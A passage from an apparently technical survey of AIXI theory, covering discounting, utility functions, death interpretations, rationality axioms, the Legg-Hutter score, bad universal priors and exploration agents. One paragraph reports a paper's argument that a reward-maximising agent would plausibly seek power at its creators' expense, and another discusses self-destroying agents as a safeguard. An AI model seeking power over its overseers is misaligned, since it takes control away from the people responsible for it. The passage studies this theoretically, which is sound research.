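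The argument also assumes that the agent keeps the same relative weights on future rewards as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which discount rules satisfy this. Let d(k,t) be the weight that the agent at cycle k puts on a reward at cycle t. Its plans stay the same in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

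d(k,t) = αₖ · d(1,t) for every t from k onwards

The agent can multiply all its remaining weights by the same factor without changing which policy is best. But if the ratio between the weights for two dates changes, the agent will reverse its preference between some reward on one date and some reward on the other.

Many rules use weights that depend only on the delay, t − k. Such a rule meets the condition only if each extra cycle of delay reduces the weight by the same factor, which is called geometric discounting. The economist Robert Strotz proved this in 1955, and Lattimore and Hutter extend the analysis to rules that change with the agent's age.

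Hyperbolic discounting fails the condition. It gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ · delay), and economists often use it to explain why people change their minds. Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow when the time comes. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth 15.3 at first and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 91.7, so the agent takes the $100.

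Looking a constant number of cycles ahead also fails. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment where the agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, which is worth 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. An agent that counts only the current cycle and the next one always plans to collect the reward in the next cycle, so it never collects it. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 in the third cycle. Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth in much the same way, but they seem to rarely fail this badly, presumably because few games reward waiting like this.

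Any rule that assigns each date a permanent weight is consistent. A fixed lifetime meets this condition, but the agent has to know its lifetime in advance. Weights of 1/t², where t counts cycles from the agent's birth, also meet it. At cycle 10, about 90 per cent of the remaining weight falls within the next 90 cycles, and at cycle 100 within the next 900. The agent therefore becomes more patient with age without revising any plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this combination. A sharp cut-off at twice the agent's age would also lengthen the horizon, but it would break the condition because a reward due at cycle 90 would have no weight at cycle 40 and full weight at cycle 50.

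Small changes in the agent's weights over time do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the resulting loss, judged by the original weights, is at most about the total change. Rounding errors in a geometric rule therefore matter little, as does cutting the rule off far enough into the future. An agent that knows it will abandon its plans faces a harder problem, which they treat as a game between its present and future selves.

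### Goals other than reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI beyond external rewards by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and percepts. The percepts therefore need not contain rewards. The extension covers, for example, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which get their utility from surprising percepts and so value exploration for its own sake.

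The paper argues that an agent maximising external reward would plausibly seek power at its creators' expense, however they gave out the rewards. A utility function would let its designers specify the goal directly. But the function depends only on the agent's history, so it gives the same utility to any two worlds that produce the same percepts. Designers who wanted the agent to protect a forest would have to define that goal in terms of its sensor readings.

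Some utility functions have no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. The agent should press the button eventually, but pressing it one cycle later is always better. To rule out such cases, the paper requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition because rewards far in the future add very little to the sum.

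### When the percepts may stop

The probabilities that AIXI's mixture assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. An agent that maximises expected utility must assign a utility to the missing probability, and that utility depends on whether the missing probability is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what happens next.

The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept can sum to less than 1. The shortfall can be interpreted as the probability that the agent dies, keeping the rewards it has already received and getting no more. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that every policy then has the same value as it would if the agent instead entered a permanent state where the reward is always 0. This can affect the agent's choices even if it has no explicit concept of death.

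Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it can change them when death always has value 0. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 1/2 can either stay alive for a reward of 0.6 per cycle or end the interaction at once. Staying alive is worth 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … = 1.2, so the agent stays alive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.8, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment takes any action that leads to certain immediate death. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

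AIXI has to estimate the danger from experience, but it only experiences survival. Suppose it gives equal weight to an environment with a 1/2 chance of ending in each cycle and to a safe one that otherwise behaves identically. If it survives ten cycles, it favours the safe one by 1,024 to 1, regardless of which one it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk from the actions it takes approaches zero if it keeps surviving. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has never tried them.

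The equation at the start of this section does not quite match the death interpretation. It multiplies the total reward by the probability of the whole future up to cycle m, so rewards received in a future that ends earlier don't count. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the original infinite-horizon definition, AIXI chooses the tiny reward. They correct this by multiplying each reward by the probability of reaching it, as the cycle-by-cycle discounted formula does.

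If the missing probability means ignorance, any continuation might follow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* values a policy by its lowest expected utility over all ways of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations. This calculation is a Choquet integral. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so the policy has the same value as if the missing probability meant death.

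When the lowest reward is above 0, the two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. No percept carries a reward below 1, so if the missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle. The table shows the values with a discount that halves every cycle, and includes rescaling for comparison.

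| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

Only the death interpretation makes the agent play safe. Assuming the worst about an unknown continuation is less cautious here than treating the end as death, because the lowest possible reward is still better than no reward. Assuming the worst also removes the dependence on the reward scale's zero point, since adding a constant to every reward raises the worst continuation by the same amount as the others.

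The choice between these treatments remains open. The death interpretation requires someone to choose a utility for every history that breaks off. The ignorance interpretation requires a rule for acting under ignorance, and the paper's authors do not think that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities instead.

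## Is AIXI the best possible agent, or only the best by its own prior?

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation is calculated with AIXI's own prior. Hutter went much further in his 2012 survey, describing AIXI as completely and essentially uniquely defined, free of internal contradictions, and likely to learn any learnable task better than any other unbiased agent. He contrasted it with Bayesian statistics, which specifies how to update a prior but leaves people to choose one.

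The case for AIXI as the best possible agent depends on two claims. The first is that a rational agent acts as if it assigned probabilities to outcomes and maximised its expected reward, and the second is that the universal prior gives it the right probabilities. The argument for the first claim is old and fairly strong. The argument for the second has been weaker since *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that some universal priors make AIXI behave about as badly as any agent can.

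### From betting odds to whole policies

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1931, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, interpreted a person's probabilities as the betting odds they consider fair. Betting at inconsistent odds can lose them money for certain. Suppose a commuter accepts a bet that pays $2 if the bus is on time and costs $3 if it is late, and a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Whether the bus is on time or late, the commuter wins $2 on one bet and loses $3 on the other, for a net loss of $1. Each bet is justified only if its winning outcome has at least a 60 per cent chance, and the bus cannot have a 60 per cent chance of being on time and a 60 per cent chance of being late.

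Later authors started from preferences instead of bets. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that people know the probabilities, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Two of these conditions are completeness, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

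Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this work to agents that receive rewards. The rewards already measure what the agent is after, so only the probabilities are missing. They consider contracts, each of which lists a gain or a loss for every possible outcome, and they call a decision maker rational if it meets four conditions:

- It has a view on every contract, which may be to accept it, to reject it, or that either would be fine.
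- It is willing to accept a contract exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse contract, in which gains and losses change places.
- It is willing to accept any sum of acceptable contracts, and any positive multiple of one.
- It is willing to accept any contract that cannot lose, and unwilling to accept one that is certain to lose.

The commuter breaks these rules, because the two bets together guarantee a loss of $1. Sunehag and Hutter prove that any decision maker who follows these rules has exactly one set of probabilities, summing to one, under which they accept every contract with a positive expected value and reject every contract with a negative one.

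The proof is geometric. With two outcomes, each contract is a point on a graph, with the gain from one outcome on the horizontal axis and the gain from the other on the vertical axis. The rule about sums and multiples makes the acceptable points form a wedge with its tip at zero. The rules about completeness and reverse contracts widen the wedge to half the graph, so a line through zero separates acceptable contracts from unacceptable ones. The slope of the line gives the odds. If it passes through the contract that gains $2 when the bus is on time and loses $3 when it is late, the decision maker gives the bus a 60 per cent chance of being on time. With more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

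Bayes' rule follows from the same construction. Suppose someone can judge bets on a pair of horse races, and the first race is already over. A bet on the second race is then equivalent to a bet on the pair that pays nothing if the first race had any other result. The probabilities that explain these choices are the ones Bayes' rule gives. Sunehag and Hutter define learning as making decisions in this way. This requires an agent to keep its earlier preferences once it knows the first result, a requirement they do not derive from the four conditions.

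Unlike a bet on a horse race, an agent's action may change the outcome. Sunehag and Hutter handle this by treating each action as leading to a separate environment with its own outcome. The agent has to be able to compare one action under one contract with another action under another contract. The theorem then yields a separate set of probabilities for each action. They extend this to a series of decisions by treating the series as a single choice of policy, made at the start. The agent's choices then fit some assignment of probabilities to future percepts, given the history and the actions it is going to take. AIXI's mixture has the same inputs and outputs.

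The agent does not have to calculate with these probabilities or contain any numbers. Sunehag and Hutter say the decision maker could be a human, a dog or a set of rules.

The most demanding condition is completeness. Someone choosing between two equally good and equally expensive pizza companies can decide sensibly by believing that one is on time more often, without estimating how much more often. An agent with one task may never need more than that. Probabilities become unavoidable only if the agent must be ready for every possible reward scheme, which is a reasonable requirement for a universal agent but a demanding one for a real agent. There are weaker axioms for agents with limited resources. Savage's theory also describes human choices inadequately, and Sunehag and Hutter instead recommend it as a design principle for artificial agents.

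### The step that consistency does not supply

Rationality in these theorems means internal consistency. An agent that is certain every bicycle will explode counts as rational as long as its bets are consistent with that belief.

To apply their result to AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter treat each policy as a contract that lists the total reward the policy would earn in each environment. The list is infinite, so they add the condition that the agent's decision about a contract must match its decision about every sufficiently long initial part of it. This excludes, for example, an agent that gives each individual environment a probability of zero and looks only at the long-run average of the list. Any rational agent that remains picks the policy π with the highest

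Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in the environment ν, and the weights w are zero or positive. AIXI is such an agent, with weights of 2 to the power −K. But an agent with quite different weights also qualifies, even if it gives the true environment no weight at all. Sunehag and Hutter have to impose positive weights as a separate requirement.

The argument for AIXI's particular weights is Ockham's razor. Legg and Hutter defend it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a typical intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its next value is 58. People reject it because it is complicated, and they get credit on the test for answering 10.

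Opinions differ on how much this establishes. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor. Number-series tests are weak evidence for the razor, since the people who write them choose series with simple rules. Even someone who accepts that simpler worlds deserve more weight still has to pick a programming language in which to measure simplicity.

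### A score that AIXI tops by definition

Written out, the Legg–Hutter score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. Legg and Hutter require the total reward in every environment to be at most 1. This spares them a discount rate, which would have given a different definition of intelligence for every value of γ. They weight environments by complexity and not by difficulty, because the two can come apart. An environment with an elaborate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

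Legg and Hutter want their intelligence score to reward the choice that looks best from reasonable prior assumptions, even when another choice turns out better by luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering "Yes", so after a few rounds any intelligent player says "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer.

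A policy's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments, which equals its expected reward in the mixture of those environments. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture, so it gets the top score. The two quantities match exactly if the score and the agent use the same environments, the same weights and the same treatment of future rewards.

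The box with two buttons shows how little this proves. With the original weights and a single press, Left scores 5/8 and Right scores 3/8. If an examiner swaps the weights of the environment where only Left pays and the one where only Right pays, Left scores 3/8 and Right scores 5/8. An agent that maximises expected reward gets the highest score whenever it uses the same weights as the examiner.

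No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Such a policy could follow a table of AIXI's actions for enough initial cycles and do anything afterwards. If γ is 0.9, a table for 44 cycles is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With only two possible percepts, that table would have about 18 trillion entries.

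### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is a less subjective standard because it does not depend on the weights assigned to environments. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard. AIXI has the largest possible weighted sum of performance across environments. Since every environment has a positive weight, a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a larger sum, which is impossible.

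In a small class, this standard can rule out foolish policies. For example, an agent that presses twice could follow a stubborn policy that always presses Left, or an adaptive one that starts with Left and switches to Right if Left gives no reward. The first three rows of the table show the expected total reward of each policy in the three environments from the box.

| Environment | Stubborn | Adaptive |
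|---|---|---|
| 1: only Left pays | 2 | 2 |
| 2: only Right pays | 0 | 1 |
| 3: a coin decides | 1 | 1 |
| 4: the first press pays 0, and the second pays 1 only if it is Left | 1 | 0 |

With only the first three environments, the stubborn policy is not Pareto optimal, because the adaptive policy does at least as well in all three and better in one. Adding the fourth environment makes the stubborn policy Pareto optimal.

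Leike and Hutter show that if one policy earns more reward than another in some computable environment, the second earns more than the first in a different computable environment. Two policies that earn different rewards must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Consider an environment that returns the percepts in that history whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action the second policy would choose, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. The first policy does worse here, so it is not at least as good as the second in every environment. The environment is computable even if the policies aren't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

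Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that never moves. Restricting the class of environments to somewhat simpler ones doesn't help much, because the environments that make the inactive agent Pareto optimal need only finitely many internal states.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

Leike and Hutter construct universal priors under which AIXI fails. One of these, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose the agent has two actions. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that it first reads m extra bits from its program, one for each cycle. It then runs the rest of the program as usual, except that it swaps the agent's two actions in every cycle whose bit is 1.

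Under the universal prior, the bits of a program are like coin flips, so the agent believes that a fresh coin flip decides in every cycle whether its two buttons swap places. Knowing that Left earned a reward in the last cycle doesn't help the agent predict which button will earn one next. The probabilities of all future percepts are the same whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same value and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the machine can rotate them instead.

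This is still a universal prior because a program that begins with m zeros never swaps anything, so every environment keeps a positive weight, at least 2⁻ᵐ times its former weight. But the construction depends on knowing the agent's lifetime in advance, and no program on the modified machine is shorter than m bits. If the agent lives longer than planned, its later actions matter again.

### A prior that enforces any policy

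The dogmatic prior does not require a fixed lifetime. It can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing Left. For every environment, the construction adds a version that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". In the simplest form of the construction, from Leike's thesis, the original environments together get a weight of ε and the added versions get 1 − ε.

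Suppose ε is 0.01, the highest possible reward is 1, and the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle from following the policy. The agent believes it has a 1 per cent chance of escaping punishment if it stops following it.

staying: 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.6

leaving: at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

The agent stays. While it does, the original environments and their threatening versions give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. After a million cycles without any sign of punishment, the agent still gives itself a 1 per cent chance of escaping punishment if it leaves. Departing from the policy once could show that the threat is empty, but the agent never does, and given its beliefs, it is right not to. If leaving would in fact bring a reward of 1 in every cycle, the agent loses 0.4 per cycle for as long as it lives.

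A far weaker threat would also keep the agent in place. The value of leaving is at most the probability of escape, so the agent stays whenever that probability is below 0.6, for example at 0.5.

A longer horizon would not help either. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, it made the agent more willing to experiment because a disappointing trial used up only one cycle. Here the agent expects that a failed trial would also make it lose all its later rewards. It becomes willing to leave only if staying is worth almost nothing, about 0.01 or less in the example.

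A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even on simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the enforced policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3, whereas tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead avoids this, because it ignores punishment in later cycles and expects almost no reward from following the policy when it thinks the policy's next guess is wrong. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at any slot machine that pays something, however good the others are.

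The same construction undermines the Legg–Hutter score. In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter take a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score and give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about it. Under the universal mixture, even a terrible policy always has some chance of earning reward later, so a small enough ε can keep the agent following the policy for as long as its actions noticeably affect the score. An AIXI with this prior gets nearly the lowest possible score when the score is computed with the original prior.

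One can also keep AIXI fixed and score it under a different universal prior, chosen to make it do badly. This prior gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The remaining 0.001 goes to the ordinary mixture, so the prior is still universal. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

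### Why a predictor recovers and an actor may not

For pure prediction, changing the machine does limited harm, because it alters the probabilities by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice of treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every machine.

With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic prior gives every environment at least 1 per cent of its original weight. For a forecaster in a deterministic world, this raises the limit on the total number of wrong guesses by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6. But the same change of machine can make an agent lose 40 per cent of the available reward in every cycle.

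The dogmatic agent still learns to predict its own policy's rewards very accurately. But a constant factor in the weights can change which of two actions looks better, and as with the untried button earlier, the agent may then never receive the evidence that would correct it. It can collect data forever without getting any about the alternative, so it may not be helped by the reply Bayesians often give to complaints about arbitrary priors, that the prior hardly matters with enough data. That reply is a good one for someone who receives informative data whatever they do.

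Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI, so no theorem can limit the effect of changing the universal Turing machine. Even a forecaster may get all of its first m guesses wrong if the shortest program for the data is longer than m bits.

### Is there a natural machine?

The obvious reply is that nobody would build an agent on these machines. Hutter's 2012 definition of AIXI allows "any reasonable" universal machine, and Leike and Hutter say that people should consider the machines behind their two priors unnatural. But it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural.

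Müller made the most serious attempt in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He starts with a simple universal machine and a string of a million random bits. The string almost certainly has no short program on this machine, so its probability is roughly 2 to the power −1,000,000. He then defines a second machine. If its program is 0, it prints the whole string, and if its program starts with 1, it passes the rest to the simple machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

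Müller proposed that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The simple machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second machine, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the simple one. He imagined a random walk over all universal machines, in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was, and these shares could be used as weights to average over machines.

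Müller proved that the walk never settles. There are endless chains of machines in which each is very likely to turn into the next, and the walk can follow such a chain and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but no single set is the natural choice. One can always rename the output strings throughout, for example by swapping the million random bits with a million zeros, and get another set that works equally well. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face the same ambiguity.

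A more modest proposal is to choose a reference machine and accept only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior for any agent with a long life, because that prior's machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. It works less well against the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a description of itself, the enforced policy and ε, which can be quite short for a policy like "always press Left". Leike and Hutter make the more basic objection that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

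The complaint that these priors are contrived still has some merit. On a machine with no special provision for threats, adding one to an environment will usually take a longer program, so the threatening version gets less weight than the original. A program about as long as the threatening one could instead give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that leaves the policy. This makes it plausible that AIXI would behave sensibly on an ordinary machine, but it falls well short of a proof. Leike points out that without further assumptions about the prior, nobody can even guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem.

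The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned the Legg–Hutter score into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple universal machine. They accept that problematic machines exist, but expected a fairly simple and natural one to produce a sensible test, and they report that it did. They describe this as a single data point, but it was the first and only machine they tried, which gives them some hope that it isn't special, and minor modifications left the results qualitatively the same. The experiment tested the score, so it is only indirect evidence about how AIXI would behave with that machine as its prior.

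*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* still calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence", but acknowledges that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in such a wide range of environments. The universal machine is one of the few parameters left to choose, and for an agent that acts, this choice can determine whether it does well or badly.

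Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine, but may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Once a designer has chosen a prior, AIXI defines the best possible use of it, including the best balance between exploring and collecting rewards, and practical agents can be judged by how much they lose in comparison. But the designer cannot use this standard to choose the prior. In his thesis, Leike writes that these results seriously challenge Hutter's expectation that AIXI would prove universally optimal. Of the optimality criteria he examined, he found only convergence to optimal behaviour to be achievable, demanding and independent of the prior, and AIXI does not meet it in every computable environment.

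## Can any agent learn to act well in every environment?

Suppose an agent faces a box with two buttons, and its first press permanently fixes its rewards. In one possible environment, it gets a reward of 1 in every cycle if it presses Left first and 0 if it presses Right first. In the other, the buttons have the opposite effects. The agent receives no percepts before it chooses. Leike, who takes the example from Hutter's 2005 book, calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

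An agent's regret is the expected total reward it loses by not following the best policy for its environment. Over m cycles, an agent that starts with Left has a regret of 0 in one environment and m in the other. Starting with Right swaps the two figures, and tossing a coin gives m/2 in both. A better learning method would not help, because the agent has to choose before it can learn which environment it is in. A prior that favours one environment helps only if it favours the right one.

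No agent can therefore count on a good outcome in every computable environment. The learning theorems guarantee only that the agent will eventually act about as well as possible in whatever situation it has reached. An agent in hell meets this standard immediately, because no policy could do better there.

### What it means to act well in the end

After a history h, let V*(h) be the value of the best policy for the true environment, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The difference is the agent's gap:

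gap = V*(h) − V(h)

Both values are on the scale of a single reward between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its gap goes to zero in every environment of some class, but this convergence can be defined in several ways. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires the gap itself to converge to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over all cycles so far. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap at cycle t to converge to zero as t grows.

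Suppose an agent's gap is 0.5 in cycles 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in all the others. The average gap is 0.002 after a thousand cycles and keeps falling towards zero, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because the bad cycles never end. It is not optimal in mean either, because the expected gap is still 0.5 at every power of ten. If the bad cycles instead fall at random, one between each power of ten and the next, the expected gap in each cycle shrinks towards zero over time, and the agent is optimal in mean as well as weakly optimal.

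An agent can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. One example is an agent whose life is divided into stretches, each as long as all the earlier ones together, and which acts badly throughout the kth stretch with an independent probability of 1/k. Its chance of acting badly falls to zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so bad stretches keep occurring. At the end of each one, the agent has spent at least half its life acting badly.

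### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and the journal version is *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

A small example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows what goes wrong. Left always pays 1/2. Right pays 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to Right never paying and 1/4 to its paying from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting dates. Its discount factor is 0.9. Pressing Right once at the very beginning, and then staying with whichever button looks better, is worth

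1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from always pressing Left. So the agent explores early on. Now suppose it also tries Right in cycle 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting date up to then, and the probability that Right never pays rises to 102/103. Another trial is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

so the agent presses Left from then on. If Right starts paying in cycle 101, the agent misses half the available reward in every later cycle and never finds out.

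This prior is not perverse, and Orseau's theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments, whatever positive weights it gives them. In Leike's version of the proof, Left gives a reward of 1/2, while Right starts a detour of cycles without reward. A detour that begins in cycle t lasts until only 1/t of the discount weight remaining at its start is left. With a discount factor of 0.9, that takes 44 cycles at t = 100 and 88 at t = 10,000. An agent that starts a detour in cycle t therefore has a true value of at most 1/t.

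Suppose the agent took such detours forever. The mixture's estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value, so at the start of late detours this estimate would have to be close to zero. But the agent could always press Left instead, which is worth 1/2 in the true environment. That environment is deterministic and no percept ever contradicts it, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent must therefore value its best policy at w/2 or more. It cannot keep following a policy that it values at close to zero when a better one is available, so the detours eventually stop for good.

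Now take an environment that is identical up to that point, but in which pressing Right gives a reward of 1 in every cycle afterwards. The agent receives the same percepts, so it keeps pressing Left and has a gap of 1/2 from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent concludes that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further is not worthwhile. This failure occurs for every choice of universal machine, though an unlucky choice can make AIXI fail much sooner.

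Bayesian agents do better over narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over Markov environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, if the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a roughly fixed number of cycles, which becomes a negligible part of a long enough horizon. The result fails if the horizon is bounded.

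### A dilemma for deterministic agents

Lattimore and Hutter showed that the difficulty also affects non-Bayesian agents. For any computable discount rule, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, even if the environments are deterministic.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, Left gives a reward of 1/2 and Right gives 0. An agent about to press Right three times in a row has a value of at most 0.9³ × 1/2 ≈ 0.36, which is about 0.14 below the optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs, because otherwise this gap would not converge to zero. Let T be a cycle after the last run. A second environment is identical until T, but after that the third press of Right in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every later press of Right. The policy never makes a run of three after T, so it receives the same percepts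 in both environments and never gets more than 1/2 per cycle. Pressing Right forever would have a value of 0.9² = 0.81, so the policy's gap in the second environment is at least 0.31 at every cycle after T.

A deterministic agent thus fails in the first environment if it keeps exploring and in the second if it stops exploring. The second environment is computable because its program only has to store the number T.

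The same paper has two negative results about weak optimality. No computable deterministic policy achieves it, because an environment can run a copy of the policy and give reward 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses. If the discount weight on cycle k is 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy achieves it, computable or not. These weights are close to the 1/t² rule discussed earlier, and at cycle t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond cycle 2t. Ruling out a delayed reward can therefore require exploring from cycle t to cycle 2t, and an agent that does this repeatedly lowers its lifetime average too much to be weakly optimal.

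### Exploring in bursts

Several agents get round these results by exploring more than AIXI does, or by choosing at random.

| Agent | How it explores | Optimality | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts (2011) | Random actions for growing stretches | Weak | Deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp (2013) | Informative actions for a whole horizon | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
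| Thompson sampling (2016) | The best policy for a randomly drawn environment | In mean | No special discount rule |
| Inq (2019) | Informative actions, one random step at a time | Strong | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI (2026) | A random action at a fixed rate | Strong, up to a chosen error | A grain of truth in its predictor |

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent goes through a fixed list of environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. In cycle t it also starts, with probability 1/t, a burst of random actions lasting log t cycles. With natural logarithms, the bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million cycles on average, but they keep occurring and getting longer. If the agent's model is making it lose reward, a burst will eventually happen to follow the best policy for long enough to refute that model.

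BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in a 2013 thesis, explores more purposefully. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes it as a combination of an agent that maximises expected reward and one that seeks knowledge. By default BayesExp acts like AIXI, but it also calculates how much information the most informative policy should yield, measured by how far the weights on its environments would move. It can predict how far new evidence will move the weights but not in which direction, because then it would already have moved them. When the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which falls slowly to zero over time, BayesExp follows the informative policy for an effective horizon.

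The agent that stopped pressing Right after cycle 100 still assigns a probability of nearly 1 per cent to Right having started to give reward long afterwards, so a late press has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. AIXI never makes that press because the expected reward is too low, but BayesExp makes it once its threshold drops below 0.08 bits. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the bursts of exploration become rare enough for the average gap to vanish.

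### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandit problems in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

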